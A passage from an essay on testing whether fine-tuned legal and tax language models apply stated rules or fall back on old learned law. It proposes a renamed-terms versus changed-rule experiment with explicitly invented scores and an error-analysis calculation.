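| Release late requests, deny the rest | Late | Release | Deny |

The first two rows are like the test the researchers ran, and the third is the missing control. The rules in their test were new to the model, so a real shortcut would have to be more general than this one. For example, the model might pick whichever action sounds like a refusal whenever a fact sounds like a problem. The researchers also propose deleting the rule or swapping it for one from another case. If the model still got nearly every pair right with no rule in the prompt, it couldn't have been using the rule.

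The same gap matters for anyone who hopes paired training will prepare a system for new laws. A new law changes the rule but not the facts, and the researchers haven't tested that case. Their results with rules from real insurance, policy and contract documents were also disappointing. The model scored 50% on 36 short questions both before and after the training. On 29 harder ones, it went from 12 correct answers to 14.

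### A test of the whole argument

None of these studies compares a realistic specialised system with a general one under both a surface change and a deep change. Such a test would be easy to design. Suppose that researchers take a general model, tune a copy of it for tax work, and give both the same 100 questions in three forms. The first uses the current law. The second renames the legal terms. The third changes a rule, states the change clearly, and uses only questions to which the old and new rules give different answers. These scores are invented:

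| Model | Current law | Terms renamed | Rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 95 | 93 | 55 |
| General | 80 | 79 | 70 |

Renaming lowers the specialised model's score by two points and the general model's by one, so neither depends much on familiar words. Changing the rule lowers their scores by a further 38 and 9 points. The specialised model also loses a larger share of its score, going from 15 points ahead of the general model to 15 points behind. The general model's lower starting score can't explain this reversal.

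The scores alone don't show whether the specialised model was applying the old rule or making unsystematic errors. To find out, the researchers could compare its 45 wrong answers with the answers the old rule would give. If 36 match, that suggests the old rule caused 80% of the errors.

The 80% figure should be lowered if the questions are multiple-choice. With four options, one of the three wrong answers is the old rule's, so a model that was only guessing would choose it in about a third of its errors, or 15 of the 45. If the old rule caused 31 or 32 errors and the rest were guesses, we would expect about 36 matches, which is 80% of the 45. The old rule would then account for roughly 70% of the errors. If the models have to calculate an exact amount of tax, chance matches are rare and the 80% needs no adjustment.

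The general model's errors matter too, because it also learned the old law. Suppose 24 of its 30 errors match the old rule. That is 80%, the same share as for the specialised model, so the effect of specialisation shows only in the number of old-rule errors, which tuning has raised from 24 to 36. If only 10 of the general model's errors match, tuning has strengthened the old rule much more.

With 100 questions, a measured gap of 15 points between the models could reflect a true gap as small as two or as large as 28, so several hundred questions would be better. The researchers should also repeat the test with several rules and several ways of tuning, because supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produced such different results in Chu and colleagues' experiment.

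A firm could still have good reason to use the specialised model despite a result this bad. It is 15 points better than the general model under the current law and 15 points worse under the changed rule, so it gives more right answers overall as long as fewer than half of the firm's questions involve the change. If the firm could identify those questions, it could send them to the general model until it had retrained the specialised one.
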